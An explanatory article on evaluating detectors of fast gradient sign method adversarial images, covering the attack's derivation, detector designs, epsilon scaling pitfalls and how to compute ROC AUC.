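# Scoring detectors of fast gradient sign method adversarial examples with AUC, and comparing them fairly

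## Adversarial images and the detectors that look for them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. In images, the change is usually too faint for a person to notice, so a photograph of a cat looks the same as before even though the network now labels it a truck. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is one of the oldest ways of making such images, and it takes little computation. A detector is a procedure for telling adversarial images from unaltered ones. Researchers usually grade a detector by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that it scores a random adversarial image above a random clean one.

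An image classifier is a function that takes an image as a list of numbers and returns one number per class. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. The function is a chain of layers, each working on the output of the layer before. Many detectors use these intermediate outputs, which are called activations or internal features. A last step, the softmax, converts the final outputs to values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, so people treat them as probabilities. The class with the largest value is the prediction.

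The loss measures how badly a prediction misses the correct label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class. It is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.30 when it is 0.1. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, which shows how the loss responds to a small change in each weight, and shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels instead. That gradient has one entry per pixel value. FGSM uses only the sign of each entry, which shows whether brightening or darkening that value would increase the loss.

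*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) gives the definition that most of the field uses. An adversarial example is a misclassified image x′ that an adversary makes from a correctly classified image x, within a distance ε of x. The distance is a proxy for human judgement, which nobody knows how to compute. Three distances are common: L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, L2 is the Euclidean distance, and L0 is the number of pixels that differ. FGSM uses L∞, so it may change every pixel, but none by more than ε. An attack is targeted if it aims at one particular wrong class and untargeted if any wrong class will do.

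### The attacks and image sets that recur

A handful of attacks turn up in nearly every paper on detection.

- FGSM takes one step of size ε on every pixel value, in the direction that raises the loss.
- The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and clips the image after each, so that no value strays more than ε from the original.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same from a randomly perturbed copy of the image. Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022), in *MEAD*, call that starting point the main difference from BIM.
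- DeepFool approximates the classifier by a linear one around the current image, moves to the nearest class boundary, and repeats until the label changes. It looks for a small change and has no fixed ε to spend.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) is an optimisation that trades the size of the change against how strongly the classifier favours the wrong class. It comes in L0, L2 and L∞ versions.
- AutoAttack runs a fixed set of different attacks with no settings for the user to tune. One of them is Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that adapts its own step size.

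Attacks with the same name can differ. BIM, for instance, can stop as soon as the label flips, or run for a fixed number of steps and push the image well past the class boundary. A detector can respond quite differently to the two kinds of image.

MNIST is a set of 70,000 small grey pictures of handwritten digits, 10,000 of them for testing. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks, again with 10,000 for testing. ImageNet is a much larger collection of higher-resolution photographs, and its standard task has 1,000 classes. Attacking it takes far more computation, so some detection papers use only part of it, and a result reported on ImageNet may come from a few hundred test images. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, drew ten of the 1,000 classes at random and had 500 test images.

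### Why reject an image instead of classifying it correctly

The more direct remedy would be a classifier that gets adversarial images right. The best-known attempt is adversarial training, which adds correctly labelled adversarial images to the training set. Xu and colleagues point out that this at least doubles the work of training, and that its success depends on whether the trainer can generate images like those the attacker will use.

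A detector has an easier job, since it only has to flag the image, and a person or another system can decide what to do next. Xu and colleagues give the example of an autonomous drone that could return to base, and Metzen and colleagues suggest that a face-recognition system could call for a human to check the person's identity. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, see a use for detection even alongside a hardened classifier, because when the hardened classifier and the ordinary one disagree about an image, the operator would like to know whether an attack is the reason.

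Another argument for detectors is that they can catch attacks that fail. Someone trying to get malware past an online classifier needs only one success and can keep trying. If the operator detects the failed attempts, they can block that client before one succeeds. This argument seems right, but the usual evaluations do not measure how well detectors catch failed attacks. Aldahdooh and colleagues, for example, compute the detection rate only over successful adversarial examples, meaning those that changed the classifier's answer.

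### A score and a threshold

A detector that AUC can evaluate has two parts: a function s that gives each image x a score s(x), higher for more suspicious images, and a threshold γ. The detector flags x if s(x) is at least γ. Granese and colleagues write the pair as a single function d(x, γ) that returns 1 if x is flagged and 0 otherwise. Raising γ flags fewer clean images but misses more adversarial ones. AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it evaluates s, and whoever deploys the detector still has to choose γ.

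Papers differ on whether a higher score means an image is more likely to be clean or adversarial. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) uses a confidence score that is higher for clean images and counts clean images as the positives. Reversing both conventions does not change the AUC, but reversing only one turns an AUC of 0.95 into 0.05.

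### Where the score comes from

The most direct approach is to train a second network to detect adversarial images. Metzen and colleagues first trained a classifier normally and made one adversarial counterpart for every training image. They then froze the classifier's weights and trained a small network, branching off one of its layers, to return 1 for the counterparts and 0 for the originals. The small network's output, which lies between 0 and 1, is the score. On CIFAR-10, branching off a middle layer worked best for FGSM and BIM images, while a later layer worked best for DeepFool images. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* describes two variants, one with a detector network entirely separate from the classifier and one that gives the classifier itself an extra class for adversarial inputs.

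A detector that uses a classifier's internal features is tied to that classifier. If the classifier is replaced, both the number of features and their distribution may change, so the old detector may no longer fit. *GraphRectify* (2026) takes this practical drawback as its starting point.

Other detectors compute a statistic that should differ between clean and adversarial images. Aldahdooh and colleagues describe one that uses natural scene statistics, which are computed from the image itself. It subtracts the average of the surrounding pixels from each pixel and divides the result by the local contrast. In natural photographs, the resulting values follow a regular distribution, which manipulation disturbs. The detector fits bell-shaped curves to these values and passes their parameters to a binary classifier, whose output is the score.

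Kernel density moves the measurement inside the network. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, start from the idea that natural images occupy a thin region of the space of features, and that an adversarial change pushes an image off it. Write φ(x) for the activations of the last hidden layer. The density at x is

K(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²),

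where the sum runs over the training images xᵢ of the class that the classifier predicts for x, and σ sets how quickly a neighbour's influence fades. An image labelled "truck" that sits far from the real trucks gets a low density, and the score is minus its logarithm. The weak point is an adversarial image that lands close to the real trucks. For that case Feinman and colleagues add a second measurement: they run the image through the network 50 times with randomly chosen units switched off (a technique called dropout) and take the variance of the predictions as a sign of uncertainty.

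Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, object that density can miss the shape of a neighbourhood. They construct a normal and an adversarial point with identical kernel densities (0.92) and the same average distance to their neighbours. Their alternative, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), asks how fast the number of neighbours grows as the radius around the point grows. If r₁ to rₖ are the distances to the k nearest neighbours in order, the estimate is

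LID(x) = −[ (1/k) Σ log(rᵢ / rₖ) ]⁻¹.

With k = 4 nearest neighbours, distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimate of about 1.7, whereas distances of 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give about 12.5. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its outer edge, so neighbours crowded there indicate high dimension. An adversarial change can move an image in any direction in pixel space, and Ma and colleagues therefore expect adversarial images to have higher LID. In their constructed example, the estimate is 4.36 for the adversarial point and 1.53 for the normal one. The detector computes LID at many layers, using small random batches of images to reduce computation, and a classifier combines the values into one score.

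The Mahalanobis distance is a distance that allows for how widely the data spread in each direction. Lee and colleagues compute the average feature vector μ(c) of each class c in the training set, together with one covariance matrix S that all the classes share, and measure

D(x) = the smallest value, over classes c, of (f(x) − μ(c))ᵀ S⁻¹ (f(x) − μ(c)),

where f(x) is the feature vector of x. A step of a given length counts for more in a direction along which clean images hardly vary. Their confidence score is −D, which is why its sign needs care. The full method also adds a small, calculated perturbation to each test image before measuring it, and takes a weighted sum of the scores from several layers.

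Feature squeezing needs no model of what clean images look like. Xu and colleagues run the classifier on the image and on a simplified copy, and the score is the difference between the two sets of predictions. They simplify the copy by, for example, cutting the number of brightness levels per colour or smoothing the picture. With only two levels, black (0) and white (1), a pixel that an attack raised from 0.10 to 0.13 is rounded to 0, which removes the perturbation. But a pixel raised from 0.49 to 0.52 is rounded to 1, so squeezing can also magnify a perturbation. Aldahdooh and colleagues mention a related method that flags an image only if the predicted class changes. As described, it gives a yes or no with no threshold to vary, so it yields a single point instead of an ROC curve.

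*MagNet* (2017) scores an image by its reconstruction error, the distance between the image and an autoencoder's reconstruction of it. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. If trained only on clean images, it should rebuild clean images well and others badly. *MagNet* uses both the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences, and the L2 distance. Adversarial images with small reconstruction errors are hard to catch this way, so the system also compares the classifier's predictions for the image and its reconstruction, which makes it similar to feature squeezing.

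### Which detectors need adversarial examples

Supervised detectors are trained on both clean and adversarial examples, while clean-only detectors, which many papers call unsupervised, are trained on clean examples alone. *NeuroTrace* (2026) still sorts earlier work this way and warns that supervised detectors may generalise poorly to attacks that were not in their training data. Several methods fall between the two categories because they take a measurement from clean data and then train another component that uses it.

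| Method | What needs only clean images | What needs adversarial examples too |
|---|---|---|
| Second network (Metzen and colleagues) | The classifier under attack | The whole detector |
| Natural scene statistics | The statistics, a fixed computation | The binary classifier |
| Kernel density and dropout uncertainty (Feinman and colleagues) | Both measurements | The logistic regression that combines them |
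| LID (Ma and colleagues) | The neighbour distances | The classifier over the layers |
| Mahalanobis distance (Lee and colleagues) | Class averages and covariance | The weights of the layers |
| Feature squeezing (Xu and colleagues) | The threshold | Nothing |
| Reconstruction error (*MagNet*) | The autoencoder and the threshold | Nothing |

A paper's description of its own method can be misleading. Feinman and colleagues describe theirs as oblivious to the attack algorithm, which is fair for the density and uncertainty scores when each is used alone. But the AUC values they tabulate are for a detector that combines the two, and they trained it on examples from each of the four attacks in their study. In a comparison with *MagNet* on FGSM images, only the combined detector has been trained on such images.

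### What the attacker knows

An unaware attacker tries to fool only the classifier, while an informed attacker looks for an image that the classifier gets wrong and the detector lets through. Aldahdooh and colleagues divide informed attackers into those with perfect knowledge of the detector and those who know its type and the features it uses, but not its architecture or training data. The common term "white-box" can mislead here because it normally refers to knowledge of the classifier, so a white-box attacker may have every weight of the classifier without knowing that a detector exists.

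Researchers disagree about how much weight to give informed attackers. Metzen and colleagues point out that full access to the detector is a strong assumption, because a system often has to show users the classifier's predictions but can keep the detector's output internal. *GraphRectify* cites work in which informed attackers often got past detectors that had looked reliable, and treats testing against them as required. Xu and colleagues report detection rates of 98% on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with around 5% false alarms, for eleven attacks that ignore the detector. They leave robustness against informed attackers to further work. Standard FGSM uses only the classifier's loss, so an AUC on standard FGSM images measures detection of an attacker unaware of the detector, however much that attacker knows about the classifier.

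## How FGSM makes an adversarial image, and its known properties

FGSM is designed for an attacker who wants to raise a classifier's loss as much as possible, but may change each pixel value by at most ε and can compute the gradient only once. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) solved this problem by treating the loss near the image as linear, as if each pixel value affected it at a constant rate.

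### The derivation

Write J(θ, x, y) for the loss of a classifier with weights θ on an image x with label y. Let g be the gradient of J with respect to x, and η the change that the attacker adds. For a small η,

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ.

The attacker cannot affect the first term on the right, so the task is to make the sum as large as possible while every ηᵢ stays between −ε and ε. Each ηᵢ appears in only one term, so the attacker can choose them one at a time. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is ηᵢ = ε, and if gᵢ is negative it is ηᵢ = −ε. Either way the term contributes ε|gᵢ|. Putting the choices together gives

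x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)),

and the linearised loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. The size of each gᵢ has dropped out of the formula, so a pixel value that barely affects the loss moves as far as the one that affects it most. A value stays put only if its gradient entry is exactly 0. The sign comes from the choice of L∞ as the distance. With a limit on the Euclidean length of η, the best step would point along g itself, and values with small gradient entries would hardly move.

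For logistic regression, FGSM increases the loss as much as any change of up to ε per pixel can. The model computes a weighted sum w·x + b, and with labels y of 1 and −1, its loss depends only on y(w·x + b) and falls as that product rises. FGSM subtracts yε from every pixel value with a positive weight and adds yε to every one with a negative weight. This lowers the product by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the largest reduction possible within ε. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a logistic regression model that distinguished MNIST 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. At ε = 0.25 on a 0 to 1 scale, the error rate was 99%.

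In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image changes. FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image, so it may miss a better direction.

### Why many small changes add up

Take a unit that computes a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, with weights of average absolute size 0.01, and let ε be 8/255 on a 0 to 1 scale, or about 0.031. If every change has the sign that pushes the sum upwards, the sum moves by

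0.031 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96.

If a coin toss decides the sign of each change instead, most of the contributions cancel. When the weights are all the same size, the change in the sum has a standard deviation of 0.031 × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017. The FGSM image and the random-sign image both change every pixel value by 0.031, so both lie at a Euclidean distance of 0.031 × √3,072 ≈ 1.74 from the original, but the FGSM image moves the sum about 55 times as far as a typical random-sign image does.

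An experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues fits this arithmetic. They trained one MNIST network on images with random noise of +ε or −ε added to each pixel, and another on FGSM images. The noise-trained network misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, only slightly fewer than the 89.4% misclassified by a network with neither kind of training. The FGSM-trained network misclassified 17.9%.

In one of the results that made FGSM known, a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4% of adversarial MNIST images at ε = 0.25 on a 0 to 1 pixel scale. In the same setting, a softmax classifier with no hidden layers had an error rate of 99.9%. A change of 0.25 is very visible, but it was justified on the grounds that MNIST pixels mean either ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits. On preprocessed CIFAR-10 images, a convolutional maxout network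 had an error rate of 87.15% at ε = 0.1. These results date from 2014 and come from networks that few people would use today, so they are more useful as history than as a baseline for a new evaluation.

### The linear explanation and its critics

The sum above grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while ε does not, so in a high-dimensional problem many invisible changes can add up to a large effect. From this, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly, whereas earlier accounts had blamed extreme nonlinearity. They could point to how well a one-step linear attack worked, and to a maxout network whose outputs, before the softmax, followed nearly straight segments as ε varied.

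Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the original sum w·x grows with the number of inputs too, so the ratio between the change and the sum stays the same. They enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each version. To fool 99% of the test digits they needed a Euclidean change of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. Fifty times as many inputs had not made the classifier easier to fool. (Interpolated pixels mostly repeat their neighbours, so this tests resolution more than it tests dimension in general.)

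They also built a linear classification problem with no adversarial examples. In both classes the left half of the image is noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half. Following its gradient from an image in the black class turns the right half grey and then white, which makes the image a real member of the other class. So linearity alone is not enough to produce adversarial examples. In their view, the class boundary must also lie close to the data, tilted so that a short step off the data crosses it.

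*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives a way to measure how linear a real network is, which neither objection does. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a network is exactly linear until some unit switches on or off, so a straight line between two images divides into pieces with a constant gradient on each, and the paper's algorithm finds every piece. The line from an image to its FGSM version crossed many pieces, usually more than a line of the same length in a random direction, whereas the linear explanation, taken strictly, would put both images on the same piece. For normally trained networks in one comparison, the median ratio of pieces on the FGSM line to pieces on the random line was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios fell between 0.99 and 1.76.

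The number of linear pieces on the path from an image to its FGSM version is weak evidence by itself that the gradient changes much along the path. A large network has so many units that some will switch along almost any line, and the gradient might barely change when they do. Sotoudeh and Thakur recognized this and compared the gradient at the image with the gradient on each later piece. The average error was above 250%, so the gradient at the image probably doesn't describe the path well.

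In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with a one-step and an iterative method. On average, the one-step attack reached only 19% of the loss that the iterative one found. The cosine similarity between the two perturbations was 0.13, where 1 means the same direction, which is still far more than chance would give in so many dimensions. So the single gradient gives enough information about where the loss rises to fool many classifiers, but the linear approximation behind the formula describes the network poorly.

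The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) found no universally accepted hypothesis for why adversarial examples exist, and Gorton and Lewis (2025) still see no consensus, but evaluating a detector does not depend on the answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis propose that the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. An attacker can then change many unrelated features slightly, and the overlaps add up to a large change in one that matters. In small models with 100 features and 20 hidden units, those with more superposition were more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced both. In a real network, ResNet18, they could test only the effect of robustness on superposition, and only through an indirect measure. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*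 (2026) connects this to an older account in which classifiers rely on patterns that predict well but are easily disrupted by small changes. In its synthetic data, the features that adversarial training dropped were exactly these fragile ones.

### Converting ε between scales

The meaning of ε depends on the scale of the pixels. Pixel values usually start as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and most code divides them by 255. The code for some networks then rescales the result to between −1 and 1, and for many it standardises the result by subtracting the mean μ of each colour channel and dividing by its standard deviation σ. Subtraction does not affect the size of a change, so only the rescaling and the division matter.

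| ε on 0–1 | ε on 0–255 | ε on −1 to 1 | ε after standardising, σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0039 (1/255) | 1 | 0.0078 | 0.016 |
| 0.031 (8/255) | 8 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| 0.063 (16/255) | 16 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 25.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 63.75 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

On standardised images, a perturbation limit equals its 0–1 value divided by σ. Since σ differs between channels, a limit of 8/255 becomes three slightly different limits. Code that applies one number to all three standardised channels therefore allows a different pixel change in each colour. The valid range also changes, from [0, 1] to [(0 − μ)/σ, (1 − μ)/σ].

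Adding the perturbation on the wrong pixel scale can ruin an evaluation without producing an error message. Adding 8/255 to an image on the 0–255 scale changes each pixel by about a thirtieth of one brightness level, and saving the image as whole numbers then removes the attack. If the image has been standardised with σ = 0.25, adding 8/255 produces an attack of only about 2/255 on the original 0–1 scale. A detector would look poor in both cases because the attack is missing or weaker than intended.

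Published values of ε also need to be put on a common scale before they are compared. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) uses ε = 0.2 × 255 = 51 and calls it very large beside the 0.1 and 0.25 of the 2014 paper, but on the 0–1 scale it is 0.2, which is less than 0.25. The 0.1 is harder to convert because it applied to CIFAR-10 images whose values had a standard deviation of about 0.5 after preprocessing. Raw CIFAR-10 values have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on the 0–1 scale, so if the preprocessing only rescaled them, 0.1 would correspond to roughly 13/255. If it also mixed neighbouring pixels, no single factor converts it. Goodfellow and colleagues also show an ImageNet picture with ε = 0.007, which they equate with the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. One level is 0.0039 on the 0–1 scale and 0.0078 on the −1 to 1 scale, so their network probably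 used something like the latter. Tramèr and colleagues write 16/256 instead of 16/255, but the difference is too small to matter.

### Variants that share the name

Two papers that report FGSM at 8/255 may have used different attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) compared several one-step methods, and later papers and software libraries have added other options.

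| Variant | What changes | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted label | y is the classifier's prediction instead of the true label | The same image as before, wherever the classifier was right |
| Targeted | x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y_target)) | Moves towards a chosen class, often the one the classifier thinks least likely |
| Clipped | Values outside the valid range return to its edge | Values close to black or white may move by less than ε |
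| Random start | A random step of size α, then a gradient step of ε − α | The gradient comes from a point beside the image |
| L2 | The gradient, scaled to length ε, replaces the sign | Values move by different amounts |

The targeted version has a minus sign because it lowers the loss for the target class. Kurakin and colleagues call it "step l.l." when the target is the least likely class.

In the linear approximation, a clipped image is still the strongest attack the limits allow, because each value has moved as far as it can in the right direction. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, describe clipping as optional, so two people using the same library and the same ε can produce different images. The report's printed formula for FGSM also omits the sign function, so anyone who coded it as printed would move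 each value in proportion to its gradient entry, which is a different attack. Papernot and colleagues ask researchers to state the library version, the attack and every setting, which seems to be the minimum a reader needs.

In the random-start version of FGSM, Tramèr and colleagues first add +α or −α at random to each value, with α = ε/2. The gradient step then adds or subtracts the other ε/2. A value moves by ε if the two signs agree and returns to where it began if they disagree. About half the values therefore do not change, and in the CIFAR-10 example the Euclidean size of the change falls from 1.74 to about 1.23. A detector that responds to the amount of noise in an image could easily score FGSM images made with and without the random start differently.

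In the L2 variant, ε is the length of the whole change to the image. On a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 step of length 8/255 is 55 times shorter than an ordinary FGSM step at 8/255, so comparing detectors across the two would be unfair.

### The size of the change

Standard FGSM moves nearly every pixel value by exactly ε, except where the gradient is exactly 0 or clipping shortens the change. Clipping matters most on MNIST, where most of each image is pure black. At ε = 0.25, a black pixel rises to 0.25 if its gradient is positive and stays at 0 otherwise. This gives the background a speckle of two grey levels, which no scanned digit has and which is easy to detect. Photographs have few values at the extremes, so almost every value moves by the full ε, and the Euclidean size of the change is close to ε√n for every test image, where n is the number of pixel values.

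At a given setting, FGSM perturbs every image by the same amount, even when a smaller change would fool the classifier. If an image would have changed its label at 1/255, FGSM at 8/255 still moves it eight times as far, well beyond the decision boundary, whereas DeepFool would stop soon after crossing it. This extra distance from the clean data can help detectors that measure how unusual an image is.

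The pattern is also regular, because all the changes have the same magnitude and their signs come from one gradient. Kurakin and colleagues say that one-step methods using the true label apply a simple, predictable transformation that a network can learn to recognise. They were discussing classifiers, but a supervised detector is trained specifically to recognise such a transformation.

### How often the attack succeeds

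FGSM does not guarantee that the model's predicted label changes, so Kurakin and colleagues call its outputs candidate adversarial images. An evaluator has to decide what to do with the candidates that fail to change the label. The section on assembling the test images covers this decision.

On ImageNet, increasing ε over a wide range has a small effect on how often FGSM fools the classifier, although Papernot and colleagues state as a general rule that a larger ε fools it more often. Kurakin and colleagues tested a normally trained Inception v3 that classified 76.8% of clean images correctly. Under FGSM, its accuracy was 40.7% at ε = 2/255, 39.0% at 4/255, 37.9% at 8/255 and 36.7% at 16/255, a drop of four percentage points for an eightfold increase in ε. With the targeted step, a similar network's accuracy fell from 30.8% at 2/255 to 27.2% at 4/255, stayed there at 8/255, and rose to 29.5%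 at 16/255.

These accuracies cover all images, including those the network got wrong before the attack, so they do not directly give the attack success rate. At 16/255, accuracy fell 40.1 points from 76.8%, so the success rate is at least 52%. It could be higher, since the attack may have accidentally corrected some images that the network had got wrong.

The same three researchers had tested larger values of ε a few months earlier in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016). Accuracy under FGSM stayed roughly level up to ε = 32/255, then fell to almost 0 at 128/255, where the noise had made the pictures unrecognisable to people as well. An attack of that size no longer fits the definition of an adversarial example, so catching it is only weak evidence that a detector is good.

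The perturbation keeps growing with ε even when the attack's success rate stays flat, so how easy the images are to detect may still change. A later section covers how this affects the AUC.

### Transfer between classifiers

An FGSM image made with one classifier often fools another, so an attacker who cannot see the target's weights can compute the gradient on a substitute. Kurakin and colleagues measured this transfer on 1,000 ImageNet images at ε = 16/255. They kept only the images that the source network classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, and counted how many of these the target network also got wrong.

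| Attack, made on Inception v3 | Fooled a second Inception v3 | Fooled Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56% | 47% |
| Basic iterative method | 46% | 33% |
| Iterative, towards the least likely class | 13% | 9% |

The iterative least-likely-class method fooled its source network more than 99% of the time, but of the three attacks it fooled other networks least often. FGSM was the least likely to fool its source network. Kurakin and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that taking many steps fits the change to the image too closely to one network's weights. Tramèr and colleagues later found that FGSM was the strongest of the attacks they transferred to their defended networks.

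Transfer also improves with ε, even when success on the source model barely changes. When Kurakin and colleagues doubled ε from 8/255 to 16/255, the number of images that fooled the source rose by less than 1%, but the number that also fooled the target rose by more than 20%. An attacker who uses a substitute model therefore has a reason to choose a larger ε, even though the change is more visible.

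Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that networks trained on the same task learn similar functions, so a direction that causes errors in one will cause errors in the others. They also checked whether networks make the same mistakes. When a maxout network and a simple softmax classifier both got an image wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time.

Most detection results come from images made with the gradient of the classifier that the detector protects. A transferred image is made with another network's gradient, and it may change the protected network's internal features less. A detector that uses those features may therefore have a different AUC on transferred images, even at the same ε.

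### Label leaking and adversarially trained classifiers

A classifier trained on FGSM images can score higher on attacked images than on clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues found this with an Inception v3, which had 76.6% accuracy on clean images and between 86.2% and 88.7% on FGSM images at values of ε from 2/255 to 16/255. They named the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the change to the image, so the change contains information about the label, and the network had learned to use that information. The effect disappeared when they trained and tested with the targeted step, which does not use the true label, and also when they used an iterative attack. They advise against measuring robustness with true-label FGSM and suggest using the predicted label instead.

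When the classifier gets an image right, the true and predicted labels are the same, so FGSM produces the same adversarial image from either one. The choice of label therefore makes no difference in an evaluation restricted to correctly classified images. The labels differ only on misclassified images, and accuracy can exceed its clean level only if some of those images become correctly classified.

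The trace of the true label may not be the only cause, because *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same rise in accuracy without using true labels. The paper's explanation is that one-step training changes the loss so that, for small ε, the gradients at the original image and the attacked image point in slightly opposed directions. The FGSM step can then lower the loss instead of raising it.

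To study that bending, Tramèr and colleagues used the targeted step at ε = 16/256 to attack an Inception v3 model trained on one-step attacks. The model misclassified 22.0% of clean images.

| Attack on the adversarially trained Inception v3 | Error rate |
|---|---|
| One targeted step | 26.6% |
| The same step, computed on an undefended Inception v4 | 36.3% |
| Two smaller targeted steps | 58.3% |
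| Random start, then one targeted step | 64.8% |

An attacker with full access to the defended network did worse than one who made the images on a different network. Adding a random start brought the error rate back to 64.8%, so the defended network had not become robust. The cause was gradient masking. The loss surface had developed sharp curves right next to each image, so the gradient there pointed in a useless direction, and a small random step was enough to get past them. The average gradient was larger than in the undefended network, so the surface had not simply gone flat. The random start also helped against the undefended Inception v3, raising the error rate from 69.6% to 80.0%, although it made the images transfer less well to other networks.

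Later work calls the sudden form of this failure catastrophic overfitting. During training on FGSM images, accuracy against PGD collapses to nearly 0 within a few epochs, while accuracy against FGSM jumps, sometimes above the clean accuracy. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) traces it to the narrow set of directions that a single step can take. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trained such a network at ε = 8/255 and tested it with FGSM at other values of ε. Accuracy fell sharply at 2/255 and was high again at 6/255. The network had learned to classify images correctly at about the same distance from the clean image as its training images, but not at some smaller distances. A larger FGSM attack can therefore be much weaker than a smaller one against such a classifier.

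Anyone who evaluates a detector alongside an adversarially trained classifier should first check how often FGSM fools the classifier. If it rarely does, the successful images are few and unusual, and an AUC computed on them describes only that small group. Running PGD at the same ε is a quick way to test whether FGSM is too weak. If PGD succeeds far more often, FGSM's low success rate is at least partly due to the weakness of the attack.

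## Computing the area under the ROC curve

Suppose a detector gives four clean test images scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and four adversarial ones scores of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. No threshold separates the two groups, because the clean image at 0.6 scored above two of the adversarial ones. At each threshold, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of adversarial images that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean images that it flags. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR across all thresholds.

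### From a list of scores to an area

The threshold starts above the highest score, where the detector flags nothing, and drops past one score at a time. Each time it passes an adversarial image's score, the TPR rises by a quarter and the curve moves up; each time it passes a clean image's score, the FPR rises by a quarter and the curve moves right.

| Threshold | Image newly flagged | TPR | FPR |
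|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | Adversarial | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.7 | Adversarial | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6 | Clean | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | Adversarial | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | Clean | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | Adversarial | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | Clean | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | Clean | 1 | 1 |

*Adversarial Detector with Robust Classifier* (Osakabe, Aprilpyone and colleagues, 2022) gives the area as the integral of TPR over FPR. Here the integral is the sum of the areas of four columns, each 0.25 wide, with heights 0.50, 0.75, 1 and 1, so the AUC is 0.25 × 3.25 = 0.8125.

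Each column corresponds to one clean image, and its height is the share of adversarial images that scored above that image. The total area of the columns is therefore the share of clean-adversarial pairs in which the adversarial image has the higher score. The adversarial image at 0.3 scores above two clean images, the one at 0.5 scores above three, and the other two score above all four. The total is 13 of 16 pairs, which is again 0.8125.

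Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this equivalence to radiologists and pointed out that it needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed. They also identified the area with the Wilcoxon (or Mann-Whitney) statistic, which gives a faster way to compute it. Rank all the scores from lowest to highest, add up the ranks of the n₊ adversarial images to get R, and with n₋ clean images

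AUC = [R − n₊(n₊ + 1)/2] / (n₊n₋).

In the example, R = 3 + 5 + 7 + 8 = 23, so the AUC is (23 − 10)/16 = 0.8125. With 10,000 clean and 10,000 adversarial images, there are 100 million pairs, but the formula only requires sorting 20,000 scores.

The pairs are random, so an adversarial image is compared mostly with originals other than its own. If the attack had turned the clean image at 0.1 into the adversarial one at 0.3, and likewise 0.2 into 0.5, 0.4 into 0.7 and 0.6 into 0.8, every image would have scored higher after the attack, but the AUC would still be 0.8125. A detector in use has no access to the original, so it has to distinguish the adversarial image from clean images in general.

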